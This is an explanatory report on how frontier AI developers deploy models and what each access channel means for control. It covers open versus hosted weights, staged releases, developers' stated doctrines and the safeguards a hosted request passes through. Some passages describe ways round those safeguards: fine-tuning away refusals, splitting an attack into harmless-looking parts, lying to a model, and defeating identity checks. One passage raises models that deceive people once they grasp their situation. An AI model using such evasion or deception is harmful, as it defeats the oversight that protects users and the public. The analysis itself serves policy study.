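# How frontier AI developers deploy their models: centralised and distributed access

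## What a developer decides when it deploys a model

Deployment is the step at which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model puts it to use, either within its own organisation or for people outside it. The models discussed here are general-purpose, meaning that one model can summarise a contract, write computer code and describe a photograph, whereas earlier AI software usually did one job. The public knows them through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the technology and its risks. Most people and organisations will therefore only ever use a frontier model on terms set by someone else.

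A model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. In training, software runs enormous amounts of text, images or sound through the network and adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. The resulting strengths, stored as a long list of numbers, are called the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on chosen examples. This takes much less computing power than the original training. A hospital, for instance, might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images.

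Developers fine-tune their own models too, partly to build in safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour. For example, they can train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. This safeguard is part of the model's weights, but someone who holds the weights can remove it by further fine-tuning. Other safeguards operate outside the model, such as filters that check inputs and outputs, and monitoring of accounts for signs of abuse. These protect only where the party running the model keeps them in place.

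Most users never handle a model's weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API) to a model running on someone else's computers. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, content filters and web access. It also distinguishes deployment, which makes the finished system available for its intended use inside or outside the company, from release, which gives others access to the model itself, as downloadable weights or through an API. A company can therefore deploy a model to its own engineers without ever releasing it, or release weights without building a product on them. The two often coincide, since opening an API to customers does both at once.

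### Four decisions inside "open versus closed"

A developer makes four separate decisions when it deploys a model, but public debate tends to combine them by calling models either open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments and developers handle downloadable models, is one of several works that rightly reject this division.

- **Who holds the weights.** The developer can keep them, place them with a cloud company that runs the model on its behalf, hand them to selected outsiders, or publish them.
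- **Who may use the model.** The answer can be anyone, paying customers, adults in certain countries, or a list of approved organisations.
- **Which capabilities are on.** A developer can enable or withhold web browsing, image input, fine-tuning, or answers on a hazardous subject, and can do so differently for different users.
- **When.** Access can start for everybody on one day or widen in steps, and the developer may or may not be able to end it.

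ChatGPT shows that a developer can let a very large number of people use its models without giving any of them a copy of the weights. OpenAI said at a briefing on 2 December 2026 that the service had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying (Mediasat, *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents*, 2026). These are the company's own counts, but ChatGPT would be very widely used even if the true number were much lower.

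OpenAI's handling of "dots", its always-on personal agents, illustrates the other three decisions. The company introduced dots in September 2026 for its Pro plan and some business plans. In December it extended them to the $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide, and to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, who did not yet have them. The payment service that lets a dot buy things works only for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI can change any of these limits from its end. It can also redesign the product for everyone. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI* (2026) that the company would merge ChatGPT's separate Chat and Work modes.

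Access of this kind is centralised because the developer keeps the weights and can monitor, change or withdraw every use. Access is distributed when other parties hold the weights and run the model without the developer's continuing consent. The terms describe who controls the model, not how many people use it, so a model that only six laboratories have downloaded is still distributed.

The four decisions are separate, but publishing the weights largely and permanently settles the other three. A licence may still forbid certain uses, but it does not itself prevent them. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can remove a model, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but copies already made remain. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas a fix to a hosted model reaches every user.

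### Solaiman's gradient of release

The standard alternative to the binary comes from Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face. From systems announced between 2018 and 2022, Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, derived six levels of access:

- **Fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer, or outside one part of it, can reach any component, and outsiders may not know that the system exists. Google's image generator Imagen was a publicly known case.
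- **Gradual or staged.** The developer releases the system in steps, and uses the intervals to study harms and watch for abuse.
- **Hosted.** People enter requests in an interface and receive outputs, and can do little else. The image generator Midjourney works this way.
- **Cloud-based or API.** Outside programs query the model and may be able to fine-tune it, while the provider tracks activity and can limit the rate of requests.
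- **Downloadable.** Users get the weights, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
- **Fully open.** Everything is available, including data and code, as with BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers built together.

More open releases make outside audit and research easier but risks harder to control. Solaiman also found that developers released language models fairly openly until 2019, after which closed and limited releases became more common, especially for the larger models of large companies.

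The gradient is an improvement on two categories, but it isn't quite a single scale. Staged release describes timing, and it can end at any of the other levels. Solaiman treats gating, the selective admission of users, as a separate choice that can apply to hosting, API access or downloads. So the levels are ordered mainly by which components the developer releases, while admission and timing vary separately. A newer version in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* drops the staged level and divides API access by whether users can fine-tune. It also distinguishes "open-weight" from "open source", since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

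### Availability and accessibility

Published weights are no use to someone who can't run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes availability, whether a developer has released a component, from accessibility, whether people can use it in practice. It divides accessibility into three parts. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, APIs, the ability to fine-tune and the skill a user needs. Utility covers what a given population can get from the model, including the languages and kinds of input it handles and the length of text it accepts.

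They applied the scheme to four of the strongest language models of early 2025. Two had published weights (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek), and the other two did not. Prices are per million tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure text.

| Model | Weights | Chips for running one's own copy | API price, input / output | Takes images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
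| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 8 Nvidia H100s, about $200,000 | $5 / $16 | No |
| DeepSeek v3 | Open | 8 Nvidia H200s, about $256,000 | $0.27 / $1.10 | No |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Not possible | $10 / $30 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | Not possible | $3 / $15 | Yes |

The Llama figure is for a compressed version. The model needed twelve chips, costing roughly $300,000 in total, to run at its original numerical precision with the longest inputs, and that excludes servers and electricity. A small university group could download Llama but might be unable to run it, yet could use Claude the same afternoon for a few dollars. Open weights did not guarantee a low API price either. Llama cost more than Claude through an API, while DeepSeek cost far less than both. The four models looked similar in technical usability. Each had a chat interface, an API from its developer or a third party, some means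 of fine-tuning, and a customised licence.

All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that hardware prices fluctuate heavily. Size matters as much as openness here, since small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. The similarity in the table also doesn't reflect differences in control. A group that runs its own copy keeps its data private, can fine-tune without restriction, and knows that the model won't change suddenly, while an API customer depends on the provider for all three.

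Ease of use also helps people with bad intentions. In the talk *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman (2025) cited the man who worked on his plan with ChatGPT before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in front of a Trump building on 1 January 2025. ChatGPT's weights were closed, but its simple interface made it useful to someone without technical training. A single case does not show how often this happens, but it does show that closing the weights is not enough to keep a model away from dangerous users.

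### Three early releases: GPT-2, GPT-3 and LLaMA

Developers learned much of this by trial. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that could continue a passage in coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale, so in February 2019 it released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

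Partners ran tests between the steps. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the outputs out of ten, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91. The small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI reported no strong evidence that misuse was happening, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. A developer can't see what people do with weights on their own machines.

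*How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), a newsletter article, reports that by August OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the complete model. It adds that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had also done so. Staging the release allowed nine months of study. It could not have allowed much more, because a developer controls the timing only until someone else builds an equivalent model.

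For GPT-3, by contrast, OpenAI did not release the weights, and in June 2020 it opened an API in a private test phase (OpenAI, 2020). It admitted only approved customers and reviewed each customer's software before it went live, considering how open-ended it was, who would use it and how its makers would handle abuse. It also said that it would cut off uses such as spam and harassment. OpenAI said it preferred an API to publication partly because of misuse, but also for revenue and because most organisations would have difficulty running so large a model. This arrangement was an early case of what researchers call structured access. It also limited academic use, as tens of thousands of people applied to the academic programme, which began with a very small number of researchers.

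OpenAI later offered evidence that the control was worth having. In a submission to an American government agency, OpenAI (2024) reported that it and Microsoft had found and disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its models. It argued that this would have been impossible with published weights, because the hackers could have run their own copies without contacting the developer. OpenAI was defending its own business model, but the reasoning holds. However, the case shows only that hosting let the company detect and expel these users after they had gained access.

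Meta took a middle course in February 2023 with LLaMA, a language model that researchers could download if Meta approved them, case by case. The licence barred commercial use, Vice (2023) reported. The following month someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through file-sharing networks, according to CyberScoop (2023). In her paper, published weeks earlier, Solaiman had called the gating of downloads unreliable as a technical mechanism, since any recipient can pass the files on. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had already leaked in 2022, twelve days after its developer first offered it as a hosted service.

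US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They acknowledged that full access to a model permits research that closed systems don't, and that centralisation could entrench large firms. But they judged that, at that stage, developers of centralised models could respond to abuse more effectively, and they asked whether Meta had considered an API or a restricted environment on its own servers. With either, Meta could have withdrawn access from a researcher who broke the rules. Because Meta sent out the files instead, its approval process controlled only who received them first.

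### The four channels

Developers commonly combine the four decisions in a few ways. With hosted access, people use the model through an app or API while the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners. Gated access is hosted access limited to users whom the developer or a government has approved. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for download. With internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use the model, whether or not anyone else ever does. A developer can deploy one model in several of these ways in turn, and can deploy different models in different ways. OpenAI, for example, hosts its flagship models but published the weights of two others in August 2025.

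| Channel | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | Which capabilities are on | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer or its cloud partners | Anyone who meets the terms on age, country and payment | The developer sets them and can change them for each plan or account | From launch until the developer withdraws the model |
| Gated access | The developer or its cloud partners | Approved people and organisations | The developer sets them, and may allow more than the public gets | Before a general launch or in place of one; the developer can revoke approval |
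| Open weights | Everyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware, or with a host that has it; a licence may restrict use | Whatever the weights can do; holders can fine-tune away refusals | From publication onwards, with no recall |
| Internal deployment | The developer | Its own staff and systems | The developer sets them, usually out of public view | Before any launch, or without one |

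## What the leading developers say deployment is for

Most of the leading developers have publicly explained why they deploy models. These companies have products to sell or money to raise, so what each one did afterwards matters at least as much as what it wrote.

### OpenAI: iterative deployment

OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It calls its approach to release iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that the company and society can learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI's early statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still relatively low.

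OpenAI makes the fuller argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025. The company used to expect AGI to come as a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to systems that changed the world. On that view, experience with weak systems teaches little about the strong one, and the best a developer can do is practise by treating weak systems more cautiously than they require. OpenAI now thinks the first AGI will be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If so, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

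Besides continuity, the argument requires that real use expose dangers that theory and laboratory tests miss. OpenAI holds that it does, since abuse of one model guides the safeguards on the next. The argument also requires society to adapt as it goes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put most weight on this last premise in April 2026, when he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that society needs to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability, and that this takes time.

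Iterative deployment allows OpenAI to limit access to a model or use it only internally. In its 2025 post, the company foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and suggests that it might test these in secure settings, limit them to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that a model has developed. The choice between these options and a general launch depends on how strong OpenAI requires the evidence of danger to be. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, thought the post required too much, because it favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

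Brundage also accused OpenAI of rewriting its history, and GPT-2 gives him some support. The 2025 post presents the caution over that model as a product of the old, discontinuous view, but the staged release of GPT-2 looks very much like iterative deployment. Altman's 2026 account is closer to this reading. He called the original worry misplaced but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

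OpenAI has since released a long series of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, which broadly fits the doctrine. This is weak evidence that the doctrine drives the releases, because a company that cared only about revenue would have done much the same. Cases in which safety and revenue favour different decisions would be more informative.

### The pledge to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. It committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

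The pledge addresses a real problem, because two developers close to building AGI each have a reason to cut testing short, and if one withdraws, the other can slow down. But the Charter doesn't specify who judges whether a rival is value-aligned or how likely it is to succeed, so in practice OpenAI itself would have to decide that a rival had beaten it.

Altman's principles of 2026 do not repeat the pledge. In them he foresees periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". That could mean a joint pause, but it commits OpenAI to nothing specific, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, two months after the new principles, so it is more accurate to say that OpenAI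 stopped repeating the pledge than that it revoked it. In the new principles, Altman promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention that the pledge had been left out.

There is arguably now a case for invoking the clause. By November 2026 Anthropic, which says it puts safety first, had drawn level with OpenAI or moved slightly ahead. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite capability measure and trailed it by three points on another. In *AI #195*, he also thought that superhuman AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued. Nobody can say whether Anthropic has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, but OpenAI has given no sign that it is considering the question, and it continues to compete.

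*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. The change shows that outsiders can't treat such statements as lasting constraints, though it doesn't show that the company became less careful.

### Anthropic: safety research at the frontier

Anthropic's founding argument is about who builds frontier models, and only indirectly about who gets to use them. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) starts from the claims that AI may transform the world within a decade or so and that nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably. Anthropic thinks researchers will solve the second problem mainly by experimenting on large models. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones and can change suddenly as they grow, that the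 most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably also need such models to prove it. Anthropic concludes that there needs to be an organisation that can train frontier models and also puts safety first. It adds that research alone is not enough, because someone must also know how to build the latest safety methods into real systems quickly.

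OpenAI had made a version of this argument five years earlier in its Charter, which says the company must be at the cutting edge of capability to be effective, since policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. In both cases, the reasoning supports having a frontier model more directly than selling one. The link between having and selling is largely financial, because a developer that trains leading models needs either customers or very patient investors to pay for them.

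Anthropic's best evidence that it took the risks of release seriously is the history of its first model. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of launching it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and introduced the public to the technology. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the company gave up a chance to be first. Anthropic also says it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable.

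The main objection is that a safety-minded developer at the frontier still adds competition, because each good model Anthropic launches gives rivals a reason to launch sooner and investors a reason to fund everyone. One commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* made this complaint when Claude came out. An employee had told the commenter that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front to keep its research relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Yet Claude seemed to be ahead of what was publicly available. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that the company described as advancing the frontier.

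These reports of private conversations are second-hand and can't establish that Anthropic made a promise. Anthropic published a looser commitment, to make every effort to avoid a situation in which safety research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technology. By November 2026 it had one of the strongest models in the world and was selling its shares to the public, so if it ever had a policy of staying slightly behind, it no longer does.

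Anthropic replies that caution has a drawback too, because the research that everyone needs slows down if the most careful developers work only with models far behind the frontier. The company acknowledged in 2023 that this was a difficult trade-off. In this reply, Anthropic explains why it wants frontier models but does not estimate how much its releases hasten everyone else's. The software researcher Andy Matuschak made a related complaint in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay. He pointed out that the essay never discusses the incentives of founders, funders and staff, all of which favour acceleration, or whether other laboratories would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

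There is now some evidence on whether leading developers influence their rivals. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. By December OpenAI was allowing at least some form of this, according to Zvi's *AI #197*. Amodei had also published a second essay on pacing the frontier, with a five-part proposal for legislation and an account of steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. A company well behind the leaders would probably have had less influence on OpenAI. But one copied practice is a small gain to weigh against the effect of several years of competition, which nobody has managed to measure.

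### Google and xAI: release through existing products

Google builds its Gemini models into its existing search engine, email and office software, and Android phones, so a new model can reach people who never decided to try an AI product. Google therefore has less need than OpenAI to argue separately for putting AI in front of the public. But a faulty model can also damage businesses that were profitable without it. Google released its flagship Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with what Zvi, in *AI #190*, called a robust safety report.

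xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, offers its Grok models partly through his social network X. Its stated aim is to understand the universe. Outsiders can infer little from this about xAI's releases, since the aim is compatible with publishing every model or none.

### Safe Superintelligence: the plan to have no product

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) set out to avoid commercial pressure altogether. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 to build superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, and to sell nothing before then. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a plan with one goal and one product, without frequent updates or attempts to top the rankings. SSI called this "scale in peace". A company without customers has no launch dates to meet, and so no commercial reason to shorten its safety work.

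SSI kept to the plan for at least two years. In July 2026 it was worth about $32 billion but had no product and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). It still called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory that month in SSI and NVIDIA's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026). SSI could do this because Sutskever had raised $7 billion from investors prepared to wait for a return. The plan removed pressure from customers, but investors could still apply pressure. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported estimates that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product.

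Sutskever's view had meanwhile shifted. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now placed more importance on AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect SSI's plans. His main reason was that people, including most of those who work on AI, can't imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they use, so they have to see them. He predicted that once AI was visibly powerful, fierce competitors would collaborate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become far more paranoid.

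He also compared superintelligence to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and has to learn each job by doing it. Deployment would then include a period of trial and error, which makes a single finished launch unlikely. The Marketing AI Institute noted that he had reconciled this with the original plan by arguing that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. But releasing a superintelligence gradually is different from releasing weaker models years beforehand so that the world can prepare. Only the second comes close to OpenAI's doctrine and would require SSI to change course.

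In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first model within days. SSI does not appear to have released one by early December.

### Why companies give weights away

Publishing a model's weights means giving away something that cost a great deal to make. Meta has done this with its Llama models, and Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China have done it with theirs. Observers commonly offer four explanations, some better supported by evidence than others.

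The best-supported explanation for releasing open weights is that it attracts developers and builds reputation. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese open-weight models, reports that researchers at the laboratories making these models see openness as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. Many also argue that an active community of outside developers sustains innovation. Alibaba and DeepSeek have loosened their licences, as they would if they wanted as many people as possible to build on their work. In 2024 Alibaba limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. In 2025 both released stronger models, Qwen3 and R1, under licences that allow almost any use.

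Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, though download counts are an imperfect measure of use. In the same month, Chinese models were the basis for 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models there. Zvi noted in October 2026 that even Microsoft had built one of its models, Microsoft-Decision-1, on a small version of Qwen.

Demand from customers who want to run models themselves is also well documented. Meinhardt and colleagues found that users liked DeepSeek's V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, even where other models performed better. Open weights also appeal to small developers because other people supply the hardware. DeepSeek and Moonshot have limited computing power, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. It is reasonable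 to guess that this influenced their decisions, but the study does not establish it.

It is plausible that companies publish weights to make a rival's product cheap, but this is harder to prove. Meta earns its money from advertising, and Alibaba has a large cloud business that can rent out the computers on which models run. Neither loses much by giving a model away, whereas a company that lives by selling access must then compete with something free. Open releases do affect rivals. The chief executive of Baidu, another large Chinese technology company, had been one of the country's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but in June 2025 Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute such moves partly to competitive pressure from permissively licensed models, though this does not show that Meta or Alibaba published weights to create that pressure.

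National standing matters mainly in China. Government support contributed substantially to the growth of open-weight development there, though according to the study it was not the only cause and is not guaranteed to last. That support made it easier for Chinese companies to publish weights, but it doesn't show that any particular company did so for the country's sake.

It is still uncertain whether companies can turn wide adoption into lasting profit, and they have readily changed direction. Baidu moved towards openness at about the time Meta began to reconsider it for its strongest models. These changes suggest that most of these companies treat open weights not as a principle but as a business strategy to keep while it is profitable.

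### Whether use reveals dangers in time

The developers disagree most over whether contact with users reveals dangers early enough to correct them. Iterative deployment depends on harm appearing first in small amounts, and on someone noticing it and responding before a stronger model makes the same problem much worse.

This often works for ordinary misuse of hosted models, because the developer can ban abusers and the damage in the meantime is usually limited. OpenAI also has evidence that use can reveal faults in a model's behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which OpenAI staff had begun to use on a limited scale. The model failed in new ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited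 access.

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It does show that tests before deployment can miss important faults. But people at OpenAI found these faults, and the company could cut off every user at once, so the episode is a better argument for a long period of internal or gated use than for an early public launch. If a smooth release counts in favour of iterative deployment and a failure counts as a useful lesson, it is also hard to see what OpenAI would accept as evidence against it, other than a harm too large to undo.

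Anthropic's 2023 essay explains how such a harm could come without warning. Some problems may appear only when systems are clever enough to understand their situation and deceive people. Until very powerful systems arrive, a world in which safety is nearly impossible might look like one in which it is easy. In that case, several years of trouble-free deployment would reveal little about the next model. OpenAI partly concedes the point in its 2025 post, which describes lessons from earlier models as useful but not definitive for later ones. Zvi makes a more basic criticism in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that OpenAI plans for AI as a tool that people direct, which is sensible for present systems but fails as a long-term outlook. Observing how people use an AI as a tool is a poor way to learn how it would act if people no longer directed it.

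Governments may not respond in time even to an obvious danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that in four years models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and that political institutions move far more slowly. Sutskever hopes that seeing powerful AI will spur governments to act. Both could be right, because the public can become alarmed in a month while a legislature takes three years to pass a law, and several generations of models can appear before it does.

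The premise is weakest where a single failure could be catastrophic. Altman gives the example of a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. A developer can't responsibly wait to learn from the first misuse of such a model, and it can't withdraw the model afterwards if the weights are public. Altman proposes building defences across society that would work against any pathogen. But those defences would have to be in place before the model was widely available, and experience with earlier, weaker models can show only that this danger is approaching.

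## Hosted access through apps and APIs

Developers claim that hosting a model is safer than publishing its weights because the host can check each request and stop serving whoever sent it.

### One request from account to answer

A programmer might ask a hosted model to find the security flaw in a login page's code. The page could belong to the programmer's employer or to a bank the programmer wants to steal from, and the request could be worded the same way in either case. Most providers put such a request through a similar series of checks.

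The provider's checks start when a programmer opens an account, which requires agreeing to rules of use and giving an email address and perhaps a phone number or payment card. The provider can turn away people in countries it doesn't serve, and people it has already banned if they return under the same details. It learns less when the customer is a business with users of its own, because the account then identifies only the business. Some people also get past the checks with false identities. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells American AI services to people in mainland China and defeats location blocks, phone and card checks, and even live biometric checks. Someone who steals a customer's API key, the secret code that software sends with each request, doesn't need a false identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering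 misuse of AI* (2026), criminals used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

Next, the provider compares the account's recent activity with its rate limit, a cap on how much it can send per minute or per day. Rate limits share out scarce computing power and make spam and mass copying slower and more expensive. But they apply regardless of what a request is for. A single question about one login page will always pass, and someone with thousands of accounts can keep each of them under the cap.

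An input filter, usually a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden subjects, then scores the text of the request. It works best when the wording makes the purpose clear, as when someone asks how to make a nerve agent. The wording of the question about the login page is weak evidence of its purpose. A stricter setting would block more attackers, but also more of the security staff who defend against them.

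If the request passes, the main model receives it along with any instructions from the company that built the product. Early customers of GPT-3 could confine a chatbot to mathematics by placing a few sample exchanges before each question, including one in which the chatbot declined to discuss politics. The model's training may also lead it to refuse. Because it can process the whole conversation, it may detect things a simple filter misses, and it could ask whether the programmer has permission to test the page. But it cannot verify the reply, so a plausible lie may be enough to get its help.

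An output filter checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it. It catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions, but is much less effective when someone splits an attack into parts that each look harmless alone.

The provider usually keeps a record of the exchange, although some business customers negotiate for it to keep little or nothing. Automated tools and human investigators can later search the records for patterns across many days and accounts. If the programmer has sent in the login pages of 300 different companies, this search will show it. The provider can then suspend the account, warn the companies and adjust its filters. By then some of the attacks may have succeeded, and the programmer can try to open another account.

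### The argument for structured access

Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gave the fullest early defence of this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper proposes that developers offer controlled interaction with a model instead of handing over the model itself. The controls have to prevent harmful use and stop users from escaping them by altering the model or building their own version.

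Some controls on use are part of the software, such as training a model to refuse, while others are procedures. A developer that doesn't want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could vet its customers and reject those who plan to offer diagnosis. Procedures are easier to change, and they let the developer treat a hospital differently from an anonymous user.

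Controls on how a model is used don't help if users can undo them by fine-tuning a copy of the weights or training a new version from the original code and data. Shevlane therefore argued that developers also need to control modification and reproduction, and that the most reliable way to do this is to keep the model on a remote server.

He reasoned that a file of weights is both information that can be inspected and copied and a tool that does useful work. A developer can't prevent misuse while allowing other uses by publishing only part of the information, because users will have either too little to run the tool or enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were sometimes offensive. They published the model but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate replies unless they found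 substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Hosting avoids this problem because people can use the tool without having the file.

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* presents developers' ability to withdraw or restrict a hosted model as a way to ease the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects become clear only once it is too late to reverse them.

Shevlane considered ways to protect models that run on users' own machines, such as encrypting the weights or making a model fail when someone fine-tunes it. He judged this difficult and worth attempting mainly for products that can't depend on an internet connection, such as self-driving cars.

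The case for hosting a model rather than publishing it is strong where the aim is to control how people use it. The case is weaker where the aim is to stop rivals from reproducing the model, because they can learn from the answers it must give to be useful. Shevlane knew of this problem and suggested query quotas as a check. The case also depends on developers using their controls for safety even when this costs them sales. Shevlane acknowledged this commercial conflict of interest and proposed that governments or independent bodies could set the rules.

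### What hosting costs researchers and customers

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of a hosted model, but they can still learn a good deal about it. Academics used the GPT-3 API to test how truthful the model was and to study its biases. However, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) point out in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that API users may be unable to fully evaluate or retrain a model's functions, whereas people with published weights can examine and change the weights directly. Research into how a model produces its answers often needs access to the weights. Experiments on a hosted model are also hard to repeat after the developer has changed or retired it.

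Shevlane suggested that developers could narrow this gap by running researchers' code on the model and returning only the results, or by giving approved researchers special logins and copies of the model from earlier stages of training. Developers would still decide who may study their products, which is a concern when the findings might embarrass them. He therefore also suggested that governments could require developers of widely used models to let outsiders study them.

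Customers come to depend on the provider, which sets the price and conditions and can learn from their use how to improve its own products. Küspert and colleagues concluded that API access may allow better guardrails but centralises control among the most powerful companies in the value chain. Small developers, such as university laboratories, often cannot afford to run a secure hosted service. Shevlane proposed a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide on access.

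### Resale through Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Many businesses reach frontier models through a cloud company instead of the developer. Amazon sells access through its Bedrock service, Microsoft through Azure, and Google through its own cloud, which offers Anthropic's Claude alongside Google's Gemini models. A bank that already stores its data with Amazon can add Claude under its existing contract. The bank never receives the weights, so access is still centralised, but there is another company between the developer and the user.

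The contract determines who monitors for abuse. In the usual arrangement on Bedrock, Amazon runs the model and the developer doesn't see customers' prompts, so Amazon has to look for abuse. Microsoft applies its own filters and abuse monitoring to the OpenAI models it sells through Azure. Many customers like this because it keeps their data away from an AI developer. The drawback is that the developer, which knows the model best, may not see how these customers use it.

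Resale also means that when a user spreads work across a developer's API and two clouds, each company sees only part of it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*, Anthropic says some of those who copied Claude's abilities did this. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified them anyway, partly because other companies had seen similar activity on their own platforms. Companies can therefore recover some of the missing information if they are willing to tell one another about their customers.

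### Withdrawing service

A provider can end access for a single user, a company or a whole country. This is easy to defend when the user is a criminal, but harder when a customer has built a business on the model.

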